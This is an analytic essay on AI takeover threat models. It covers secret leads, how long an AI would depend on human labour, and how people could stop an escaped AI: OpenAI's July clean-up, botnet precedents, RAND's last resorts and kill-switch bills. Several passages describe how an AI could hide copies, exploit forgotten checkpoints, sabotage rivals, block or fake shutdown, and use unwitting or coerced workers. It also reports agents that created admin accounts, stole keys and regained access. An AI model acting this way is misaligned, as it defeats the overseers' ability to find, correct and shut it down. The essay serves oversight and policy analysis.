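Spies helped the Soviet Union a great deal. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American bomb, passed details of its design to Moscow, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy. Soviet leaders also knew after Hiroshima that such a bomb would work. They still had to find uranium and build reactors and a plutonium plant, which took much of the four years.

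In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the silence probably meant the West was working on a bomb. Barnett thinks a secret AI programme might attract attention in a similar way, because few people can advance the most capable AI and others would notice if a government recruited many of them. An AI could use copies of itself as researchers instead, so no well-known scientist would have to drop out of public view.

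A technological lead that doesn't depend on factories can end without spying, because others can make the same discovery independently. Public-key cryptography, for example, lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. James Ellis, at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in January 1970 that this was possible in principle, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in November 1973. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, who knew nothing of this work, published the idea in November 1976, and three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found essentially the same method as Cocks in 1977. GCHQ's lead had lasted nearly seven years for the idea and less than four for the method. The agency made little use of the discovery while it was ahead, and didn't reveal its work until December 1997, two decades after its lead had ended.

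Some leads last longer. By 1974, researchers at IBM knew a powerful way to attack ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. They used it to strengthen a cipher that later became an American government standard, and kept the technique secret after discussing it with the National Security Agency. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it in 1990, about 16 years later. Some older secrets may still be hidden, so the known cases probably understate how long secret leads last.

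An AI could avoid some of the things that helped rivals catch up. It wouldn't have to demonstrate its technology before using it, so nobody would learn what was possible the way they did from Hiroshima. It might also avoid leaks like those from Klaus Fuchs, who gave atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, if its copies kept quiet about each other as OpenAI's agents did in July. The developer's records could still expose the AI.

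Independent discovery would be harder to prevent. AI companies work on many of the same problems with similar methods, so another company might well find what an AI was hiding. AI would speed up their research too. If it doubled the speed of research everywhere, a lead like GCHQ's four years might last only two. The AI could sabotage other companies' research, as Sable does, but that would give more people a chance to catch it.

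Rivals could also steal the technology, and much faster than the Soviet Union did. Lifland and colleagues warn that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the method and perhaps even the weights. The largest open-weight models take up only about a terabyte, according to Barnett, so a thief with enough chips could have a model of that size running within days. But while Soviet leaders could control the weapon Fuchs gave them, anyone who caught up with a hidden AI by stealing its weights would be running another copy of it, quite possibly with the same aims.

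## How long an AI would depend on people

An AI's secret lead may be worth much less than it seems until machines can make its chips, maintain its buildings and run its power stations without people.

Ajeya Cotra proposed the term *self-sufficient AI* for that point in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in January 2026. She defines it as a population of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots that support them, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She thinks it might exist within five years and probably will within ten.

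How long an AI would need people depends on what companies have built as well as on how capable AI is. An AI that could run a mine with robots isn't self-sufficient if people still run the mines.

### Replacing a failed chip

Replacing a failed chip in the data centre where the AI runs takes many steps, and people still do part of almost every one.

| Step | What machines do | What people still do |
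|---|---|---|
| Finding the fault | Software detects the failure and moves the work to other chips | Often nothing |
| Fitting a new chip | Software identifies the faulty server | A technician opens the server and swaps the part |
| Delivering the chip | Software tracks stock and plans routes | Warehouse staff, drivers and pilots move it |
| Making the chip | Automated equipment carries silicon wafers around the factory and etches circuits into them | Engineers and technicians adjust and repair the equipment |
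| Making the factory's equipment | Precision tools make many of the parts | Specialists assemble, install and service it |
| Supplying raw materials | Diggers and furnaces do the heavy work | Miners and plant operators run and repair them |
| Supplying electricity | Control systems balance supply and demand | Crews maintain power stations and mend lines |

An AI could keep running for years without new chips. If 10% of its working chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, half would still work after about six and a half years. It would need people sooner for electricity, because most power grids would probably fail within days or weeks without people to deliver fuel and repair faults. Solar panels and batteries might keep a few data centres running for longer, but the AI couldn't replace those either.

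Cotra points out that the AIs could at first make more copies of themselves without new hardware, by making their code more efficient. Eventually they would run out of such improvements and need more chips, which would require more mines, factories and power plants.

### From barely coping to needing no help

Later in 2026, also in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra described three milestones on the way to full automation. She starts with farming. Taking away modern farm machinery would probably cut harvests by well over 90%, but taking away the people would cut them by 100%, because the tractors would just sit there. Her milestones apply the same test to any sector:

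- *Adequacy*: removing all the people would cut output by less than 100%, so machines can just barely keep the sector going.
- *Parity*: removing the AIs would slow the sector down more than removing the people would.
- *Supremacy*: removing the people would increase output. Chess has reached this stage, since a human partner adds nothing to a good chess program.

Cotra applies these milestones separately to AI research and to AI production, which includes everything needed to build and power AI systems. Adequacy in production is slightly weaker than self-sufficiency, because machines that could make a few chips a year on their own would qualify even if their old chips were failing faster than they could replace them.

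She expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, if it hasn't already. Parity could follow a couple of years later, and supremacy less than a year after that. The resulting AIs could probably learn physical skills from far less data than current systems need. She thinks automating production would then mainly require putting AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate.

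Her forecast of five to ten years also assumes that companies will want to automate. AI companies already automate as much of their own research as they can, and she expects chipmakers and their suppliers to automate too because it would make production faster and cheaper. If a supplier were slow to automate, an AI company could try to do that supplier's work itself. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical obstacles would delay the industry by more than a couple of years once AI was capable enough.

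### Cotra's debate with Timothy B. Lee

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in the magazine Asterisk in 2026, is a debate between Cotra and Lee about when AI could become self-sufficient. Lee, who writes about robots and self-driving cars, gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% or 20% chance that it never arrives.

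Lee's main reason is that machines that work well in a trial can take many years to spread. Six years before the debate, he watched Starship's delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company is now far bigger, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, but predicting when it would reach 99.99% proved very hard. Some of that delay came from the need to operate safely among the public, which matters less inside a chip factory but just as much on the roads and power lines that supply it.

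Cotra and Lee also disagree about why humanoid robots are still of so little use. Cotra mostly blames the software that controls them, which better AI should improve. Lee thinks the hardware is a serious problem too, because robots lack the touch and fine control of a human hand, use too much energy and break down too often.

Cotra probably has the better argument about hands. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that amputees have farmed and welded with split hooks, which are two rigid fingers with no sense of touch. Operators have also handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s. Lee himself accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps after people redesigned other machines with bigger knobs.

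Breakdowns are a stronger reason to think an AI would depend on people. Suppose 100 million robots each work 100 hours a week, break down once a week and take five hours to repair. Robots that could repair each other would spend only 5% of their working time on repairs, but otherwise the work would take 12.5 million full-time human mechanics.

Lee also argues from tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by reading and experimenting. Her first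 answer is stronger for common tasks than for rare emergencies, which produce little data. An AI could check whether it was ready by running a factory without staff for a few months, but people would certainly notice.

Clara Collier, who chaired the debate, asked how AI could automate the thousands of industries that supply chipmakers, many of which have less reason to automate. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do most of this, much as chatbots learned to write essays and answer history questions at around the same time. Lee gives the examples of people who climb telephone poles to replace cables and the one person who has to be at a particular mine in Chile. Robots might do 99% of such jobs and still need somebody nearby for the rest.

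Companies seeking profit may not close that gap. Cotra expects demand for AI chips to create enormous pressure to build more factories, and Lee agrees that building them would be profitable. But he doubts that replacing the workers would make factories run much faster, and he expects it to stay cheaper to pair a simple robot with a person than to build a robot that can do everything. A company that wants cheap chips can stop after automating 99% of the work, and only an AI that wanted to be rid of people would have a strong reason to automate the rest.

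Cotra's forecast doesn't depend entirely on humanoid robots, because a superintelligent AI might direct people and robots in laboratories to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that duckweed, a floating plant, can double its mass in under 48 hours. A gram of something that kept doubling every two days would weigh about a thousand tonnes after 60 days, which is less time than OpenAI took to stop its agents. Nobody knows how to build a useful machine that does this. Lee compares the problem to building an aeroplane that can land on a branch like a bird, and thinks the technology might take decades to develop.

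Lee and Cotra largely agree about what evidence would change their minds. Both would watch how many humanoid robots companies make and how capable the robots are, and Lee would pay particular attention to their cost and how easy they are to repair. If robotics advanced quickly but companies made few humanoids, he would take it as a sign that people would remain essential. Cotra would also count specialised machines. She wants somebody to map the whole AI supply chain, work out how many people it needs, and track that number over time. She would move her dates later if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next couple of years.

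### How fast robots and factories could multiply

The number of humanoid robots is rising fast. Makers shipped more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, according to the research firm Counterpoint, cited in Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026), compared with just over 13,000 in all of 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Counts vary a lot, though. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports an industry estimate for China alone that is nearly twice Counterpoint's worldwide figure for the first half of 2026.

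Most of these robots do nothing that an AI would need to survive. Counterpoint Research (2026) found that over 60% of those shipped in the first half of the year were for entertainment, research or producing training data. Only 18%, or about 4,000 robots, went to factories and warehouses. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, cites an assessment that humanoids in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans". So far Lee's preferred measure shows a boom in humanoids but little sign that they can replace workers.

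Other kinds of robot are far more common, as Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate for the research group Epoch AI:

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Time for yearly production to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
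| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Small differences in these rates change the dates a lot. Suppose companies make 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and none wears out. The total would pass 100 million in 2032 if production doubled every six months, in 2036 if it doubled every year, and in 2045 if it doubled every two years. Whether production doubles every year or every two could explain much of the gap between Cotra's ten years and Lee's twenty or more. But Lee would say today's robots aren't good enough to count.

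If production of humanoid robots doubled every six months, factories would make nearly 13 million in 2030. Denain and Rivière think 5–10 million a year is plausible by the end of 2030 if robots suddenly become very useful at the end of 2027, and that more than 15 million would take unusual luck. The main shortage is of precision gearboxes for the joints, as the world currently makes enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. New factories take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually more than two years in the West. It would also take a lot of people, at first, to build the robots that might replace them. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 40,000 construction workers and 40,000–120,000 factory staff.

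Once robots can build more robots, growth could be much faster. Binder uses American government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He calculates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output in about a year, or well under two years allowing for construction delays, compared with Hanson's figure of fifteen years for today's economy. Much of the difference comes from the automated economy reinvesting more of its output. People now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, partly because extra factories would have nobody to work in them.

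Binder's calculation starts with AI that can already do the work people do, but he still expects growth to begin slowly, with electricity generation taking about four years to double and another two to double again. *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), a post introducing an interview with him, objects that his analysis shows such growth is possible but says very little about how likely it is. Cotra told Wiblin that sceptics often cite the past 100 to 150 years, when growth in the richest economies stayed at about 2% a year despite electricity and computers. She replies that none of those inventions could do all the work needed to make more of itself.

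Binder argues that it would hardly matter if machines couldn't do one task in 20, because people freed from the other 19 could do it. Production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. This is a good answer to doubts about growth, but it doesn't make the AI any less dependent on people. If the people doing the remaining task disappeared, production would stop, however large the economy had become.

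### Whether dependence would protect people

An AI that needs people could still rule them, just as human tyrants have always depended on the farmers and soldiers they ruled. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control of it while still relying on people for essential physical work.

The AI might not have to force anyone to help it. Most of the people involved in replacing a failed chip work for wages and don't know whose program will run on the new one. An escaped AI that rented computers online would pay for their labour through the rental price, so it could survive for as long as it had money and looked like an ordinary customer.

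Keeping those people working would be much harder once they recognised the AI as an enemy. Cotra guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people, far too many for an AI to coerce without something like a government or an army. If the number fell to thousands or hundreds, she thinks a few willing defectors or coerced workers could be enough. She and Lee discuss how people could do the work without much skill, by wearing cameras and earpieces while an AI tells them exactly what to do. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can replace people, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. He also thinks it would take far more than a thousand people, because the work is spread across the world.

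Any secret helper might expose the AI, so if it had to stay hidden, it would do better with workers who didn't know what they were working for.

An AI could also wait for people to build the automated economy themselves. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a worker who costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock. He expects any state that banned such robots to lose the business to its neighbours, and any country that refused them to fall behind its rivals. An AI with hidden aims would then need influence over the software running these openly built factories, rather than secret factories of its own. An AI inside a leading developer might already have that influence.

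How much an AI's need for people protects them depends on what the AI is trying to do. To survive, it needs electricity, working chips and some people to look after them. To hold power, it needs enough people to obey it, or enough automated weapons to force them to, and it can leave much of the physical work to humans. It needs to run the whole supply chain itself, from mines to power plants, only if it wants to do without humans altogether.

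An AI couldn't build that chain in a period as short as OpenAI's 68 days, because even a single robot factory takes at least six months. But it could gain some control of an AI company in that time and rely on people to build the rest over the following years. Cotra expects a period when AIs do most of the research, robots are everywhere and people still do odd jobs throughout the supply chain. She thinks nobody will be sure during that period whether the AIs could manage without people.

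## Whether an AI could still be stopped once recognised

People run the power stations and own the machines that an AI needs, so they have many ways to stop it. How well these would work depends mostly on where the AI is running. A developer can stop an AI on its own computers without asking anyone. If copies are on a few known outside machines, the owners have to help. If copies are scattered across many countries, somebody has to find them first.

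### On the developer's machines

The best-documented attempt to stop a misbehaving AI is OpenAI's clean-up after 19 July 2026. According to OpenAI's technical report, in the first hours of 20 July responders shut down six programs agents had started, removed 22 administrator accounts agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas agents had used for messages. Later that day, the responders blocked the hacking test completely and cut the research systems' links to the internet.

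By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down everything that used the main model's family and had locked up the weights. Two days later the company stopped all training and use of the main model and models derived from it, so the earlier shutdown may not have covered everything. On 29 July staff shut down another model in the family, a little-used *checkpoint* (a version saved during training).

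OpenAI had full control of its own machines, yet it took ten days after the alert to reach the last known copy. The delay did no known harm, but an AI trying to survive would look for a version like this, which few people use and nobody remembers. OpenAI is now building tools that can halt every test of a given type, or every test that uses a given agent, across the company. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically if the staff on call don't answer an alert.

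Stopping a model also doesn't remove what it has left behind. On 19 July, agents running a different model found a key and some code that earlier agents had left in shared storage, and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI therefore began rebuilding the affected cluster from scratch.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* cites a reporter's note that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had permanently deactivated the model. But according to the technical report, OpenAI moved the weights to restricted storage, so somebody could run the model again.

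The July agents didn't fight the shutdown. An AI that controlled the company's systems, like the swarm Cotra imagines, might block the shutdown commands or fake reports that they had worked. Staff could still cut power to the building if they were willing to stop everything else running there.

### On a few known hosts

The July agents' model never left OpenAI's computers, but OpenAI couldn't clean up everything alone because the agents also used other companies' systems. They kept stolen keys and attack programs in an account on an outside storage service, and launched attacks from a customer's application hosted by the cloud company Modal.

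The more hosts an AI has copied itself to, the less likely it is that every copy will be shut down. Suppose each host independently has a 90% chance of shutting its copy down within a day. The chance that all of them succeed is 59% with five hosts and 12% with 20. An AI that noticed the first shutdowns could use the delay to move its remaining copies, so the hosts would do best to act at the same moment, and they would have to plan this without the AI finding out. In July the agents obtained credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging system, so the victims might not have been able to discuss such a plan there safely.

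A government can force a company to act quickly. On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order arrived that afternoon, according to Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive*, and Anthropic obeyed although it disagreed with how the government had handled it. Fortune (2026) reports that the order applied even to foreigners on Anthropic's staff, and that the company disabled both models for everyone late that night.

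This shows that a government can take a leading model away from its users within hours if one law-abiding company runs it. A stolen copy on a rented server abroad would be much harder to shut down.

### Scattered across many countries

Nobody has yet had to remove an AI that has spread across many computers, but security specialists have fought botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, for decades. Conficker began infecting Windows computers in November 2008, a month after Microsoft published a fix for the weakness it used, and soon controlled millions of them. Each day the program used the date to generate 250 web addresses, which infected machines checked for instructions. Defenders analysed the program, calculated the upcoming addresses and registered them first. Conficker's makers then raised the number to 50,000 a day, and the defenders had to get help from the bodies that manage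 web addresses in more than 100 countries.

By April 2009, about five months after Conficker appeared, this effort had largely cut the makers off from their botnet. But nearly a million machines were still infected six years later, because their owners had never cleaned them.

The Mirai malware appeared in August 2016 and hijacked as many as 600,000 devices, such as cameras and home routers. That October it helped make many well-known websites unreachable for much of a day. Its three makers pleaded guilty in December 2017, but one of them had published the code more than a year earlier, and other criminals have been making new versions ever since. Open-weight AI models would cause the same problem, because anyone with a copy could keep running and modifying it.

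Botnets can also recover when people are actively running them. In January 2021, police from several countries seized the servers behind Emotet, a botnet that criminals used to deliver other harmful programs. In April they used its own update system to remove it from infected machines, but it was back by November.

A scattered AI would be harder to stop than these botnets in some ways. Machines infected with Conficker were mostly harmless once they lost contact with its makers. A copy of an AI could make its own plans and change tactics without a programmer, so cutting its communications wouldn't disable it.

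However, Conficker could survive on any neglected office computer, while a capable AI needs expensive chips that somebody is usually paying for. Investigators who had the AI's weights could also run the model in a sandbox to see how its copies tended to hide.

### RAND's last resorts

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study for the American research institute RAND, Vermeer (2025) examines three options the United States could use alone and at short notice against a rogue AI that had spread around the world.

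The most violent way to stop the AI would be to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that their electromagnetic pulses damage electronics below. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Even then, the pulse might not destroy the AI's computers, because a windowless building with metal walls can weaken it tenfold.

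Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions could wreck power grids that people need more urgently than the AI does, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a war. Vermeer doubts that the option is viable. He notes that if officials knew which data centres the AI was using, they could cut the power to those sites instead.

The aim of shutting down the internet would be to stop the AI from spreading and its copies from coordinating. One approach is to disrupt the system that directs traffic between networks, but this would require control of most of the world's largest network operators, many of them outside the United States. Another is to disable the internet's address book, which turns website names into the numbers that computers use to reach them. Vermeer thinks this might be easier, because nine of the 12 organisations that run the address book's central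 servers have their headquarters in the United States. But other computers keep their own copies of the addresses for a while, and an AI could use the numbers directly.

The third approach is to disconnect the cables and exchange points that carry internet traffic. There are more than 600 active or planned undersea cables and over 1,000 exchange points. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but some would get through on private cables and satellites.

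All these methods would disrupt banking, public safety and the control of power and water supplies. They also wouldn't remove copies that were already running, and people would have to organise their removal without the internet.

Vermeer's last option is to fight the rogue AI with other AI. He describes "digital vermin", programs that would spread between computers and use up the processing power the rogue AI needed, and "hunter/killer AI", which would track down its copies and delete them. He considers these tools more likely to work than the other options and less destructive, but they are highly speculative. A hunter/killer AI would need enough freedom to beat a clever opponent, which might make it hard to control. It would have a large advantage in computing power, because governments could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to rely on what it could steal.

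Vermeer concludes that none of these tools is likely to be reliable, and that governments should plan a joint response before they need one. But his scenario is close to the worst case. He assumes that the AI can already survive without human maintenance, which Cotra expects to take years and Lee decades. He also deliberately leaves out local measures, such as isolating networks or switching off particular data centres, which would work best early on. The study gives strong reason to act before an AI has spread everywhere, but little reason to think that people would be helpless as soon as one escaped.

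### What governments could lose for good

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett considers how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI in general. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt to the development of superhuman AI, and he describes 15 ways this could happen. He rates four of them as reversible, including AI companies' political influence and countries' refusal to allow inspections. Six would be difficult to reverse, such as the spread of chips that nobody is tracking. The other five he considers almost impossible to reverse:

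- *Better algorithms* reduce the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model, and nobody can make the world forget them.
- *New kinds of AI* might need far less computing power for training, or gain dangerous abilities from thinking for longer.
- *Training a catastrophically dangerous model* creates a file that is easy to copy, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone.
- *Releasing such a model*, or letting someone steal it, allows people to run it on small groups of chips that no one monitors.
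- *Releasing an AI that can look after itself* adds an opponent that can find new computers and resist attempts to shut it down.

OpenAI's search in July shows why it is so hard to prove that a model has been deleted. Training normally leaves many saved versions on many machines, and OpenAI overlooked one for several days although it had every reason to find them all. A rival country would have even less reason than OpenAI to believe that none was left.

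Barnett's definition of "catastrophically dangerous" includes models that could do no great harm themselves but could substantially help to build one that would. Governments could therefore pass one of these points while every AI was still behaving well. He also thinks they might not know they had passed it until afterwards, because nobody can say in advance how many untracked chips would be too many or which abilities a model will have.

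His plan for restraint relies on stopping dangerous models from being trained, because training takes far more chips than running a model afterwards. By a common approximation, learning from a *token* (a word or part of a word) takes about three times as much computation as writing one. Learning from 20 trillion tokens would therefore take as much computation as writing 60 trillion, which would take one copy about 19,000 years at 100 tokens a second. To finish training in three months, the developer would need as much computing power as about 76,000 copies running at once.

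An inspector trying to prevent training can concentrate on a few enormous sites, but once the model exists, the inspector has to watch every group of chips large enough to run a single copy.

### Where the chips are

Chips also give defenders their greatest advantage. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, according to Barnett, and a small number of factories make nearly all of the best chips. A site with tens of thousands of chips is hard to hide because it needs a lot of electricity and cooling. Its operators can also turn it off. An AI outside these sites would have much less computing power than the people trying to stop it.

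Even a small share of the world's chips could run many copies of an AI. Suppose there are 20 million advanced chips and governments can control 99% of them. The other 200,000 could run 20,000 copies of a model that needs ten chips per copy. Defenders would have 99 times as much computing power, so the AI would be very unlikely to dominate the world. But 20,000 skilled agents with no reason to hold back might do catastrophic damage before anyone found them.

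The advantage is also shrinking. Barnett reports that the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly, and smuggled chips don't appear in official records. He recommends chips that stop working unless they report their location. He also wants small customers to rent computing power from large data centres instead of buying their own chips. Both measures would be much easier to introduce before the chips are sold.

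### Whether people would use the switch

People might be able to stop an AI and still decide not to. In November 2026, outages hit email, air travel and banking in the United States. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that officials investigated and found no cyberattack or coordinated foreign operation. Switching off an AI that thousands of businesses relied on could cause similar disruption. The people who ordered it would get the blame, and they might never be able to prove they had prevented something worse.

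The outages also show how unclear the evidence might be. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which players acted as the president's national security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The players needed to establish who was behind the attack before deciding how to respond. If real advisers suspected China, they might prepare to retaliate against it when they should be asking for its help.

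False alarms would make people slower to act. Suppose a company gets one alarming report a month that turns out to be harmless, and one report in ten years that is real. Only about one alarm in 121 would be real. If each shutdown cost $10 million, acting on every alarm would cost $1.21 billion over the ten years, which is cheap if it prevents a catastrophe. But staff who had stopped the company's work 60 times for nothing would be under great pressure to ignore the next alarm. Smaller responses, such as pausing one group of agents for an hour, would help because they would cost less, so people could use them often.

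Governments also worry that if they stop their own AI companies, they may lose ground to a rival that doesn't, and they can't easily check what the rival is doing in secret military data centres. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites even though they deeply distrusted each other. However, those inspectors were looking for missiles, which are much harder to copy than the files that make up an AI.

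Even talking about shutdown powers can cause diplomatic trouble. Mowshowitz notes that Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, had reportedly told diplomats to play down talk of an American "tech kill switch" a day before two members of Congress proposed one for AI. Foreign customers have reason to object, since the June order showed that Washington could cut them off from a model overnight.

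### After a warning shot

OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot", and what followed is the best available evidence of how people would respond to a larger incident. The company paused reinforcement learning, which trains models using rewards, on the newest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August, at what it described as significant cost.

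Platformer reports that nearly 1,400 employees of technology companies asked the American government in July to prepare for a coordinated slowdown. They included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Industry leaders rarely ask for the means to slow their own industry down, and this request would make a strong government response easier if the danger became more obvious.

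Politicians also moved quickly at first. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful AI to be able to shut it down. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so in an emergency, and Roll Call (2026) reports fines of up to $20 million a day for refusing. *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026) cites polling in which 86% of voters supported such a requirement. Lieu argues that the June order was an improvised use of trade law that offered no option between inaction and "a shutdown felt around the world". His bill would have officials try milder restrictions first.

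Agreement on the principle didn't produce a law. In mid-September, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported three AI bills in the Senate, none with a timetable for a vote. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window for action before the November elections as "essentially shut".

On 16 September, John Kennedy, a Republican senator, tried to pass his own kill-switch bill without a full debate, a move that a single objection could block. Rand Paul, another Republican, objected. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a committee to study the dangers of superintelligent AI instead, and Kennedy replied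 that another study could cause more delay.

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, thinks the whole debate is confused. He told NBC News that AIs don't yet "autonomously grab computers" and resist shutdown, and he would rather require companies to monitor them. He is right that no AI is known to have done this outside a test. But a kill switch is most useful before an AI can spread by itself, because afterwards it would reach only the developer's copies. Monitoring and shutdown also depend on each other, as OpenAI found in June, when its staff received an alert but let the test continue.

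Giella found little progress towards federal rules by 19 November, about four months after OpenAI's disclosure. In that time, an AI that doubled its resources every ten days would have increased them more than 4,000-fold. In a real emergency, though, the government could issue an order like the one in June without waiting for a new law. July's agents also did too little damage to force anyone to act. An attack that killed people or closed hospitals would probably bring a much faster response, but an AI careful enough to be a serious threat would have good reason to avoid such an attack until it was ready.

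The proposed laws would also be least useful against copies that had already spread. Kennedy's bill would leave the developer in control of the kill switch, which would be a poor arrangement if an AI had gained control of the company from inside. Lieu and Moran would let the government order a shutdown, but Mowshowitz points out that nobody can build a kill switch into an open-weight model.
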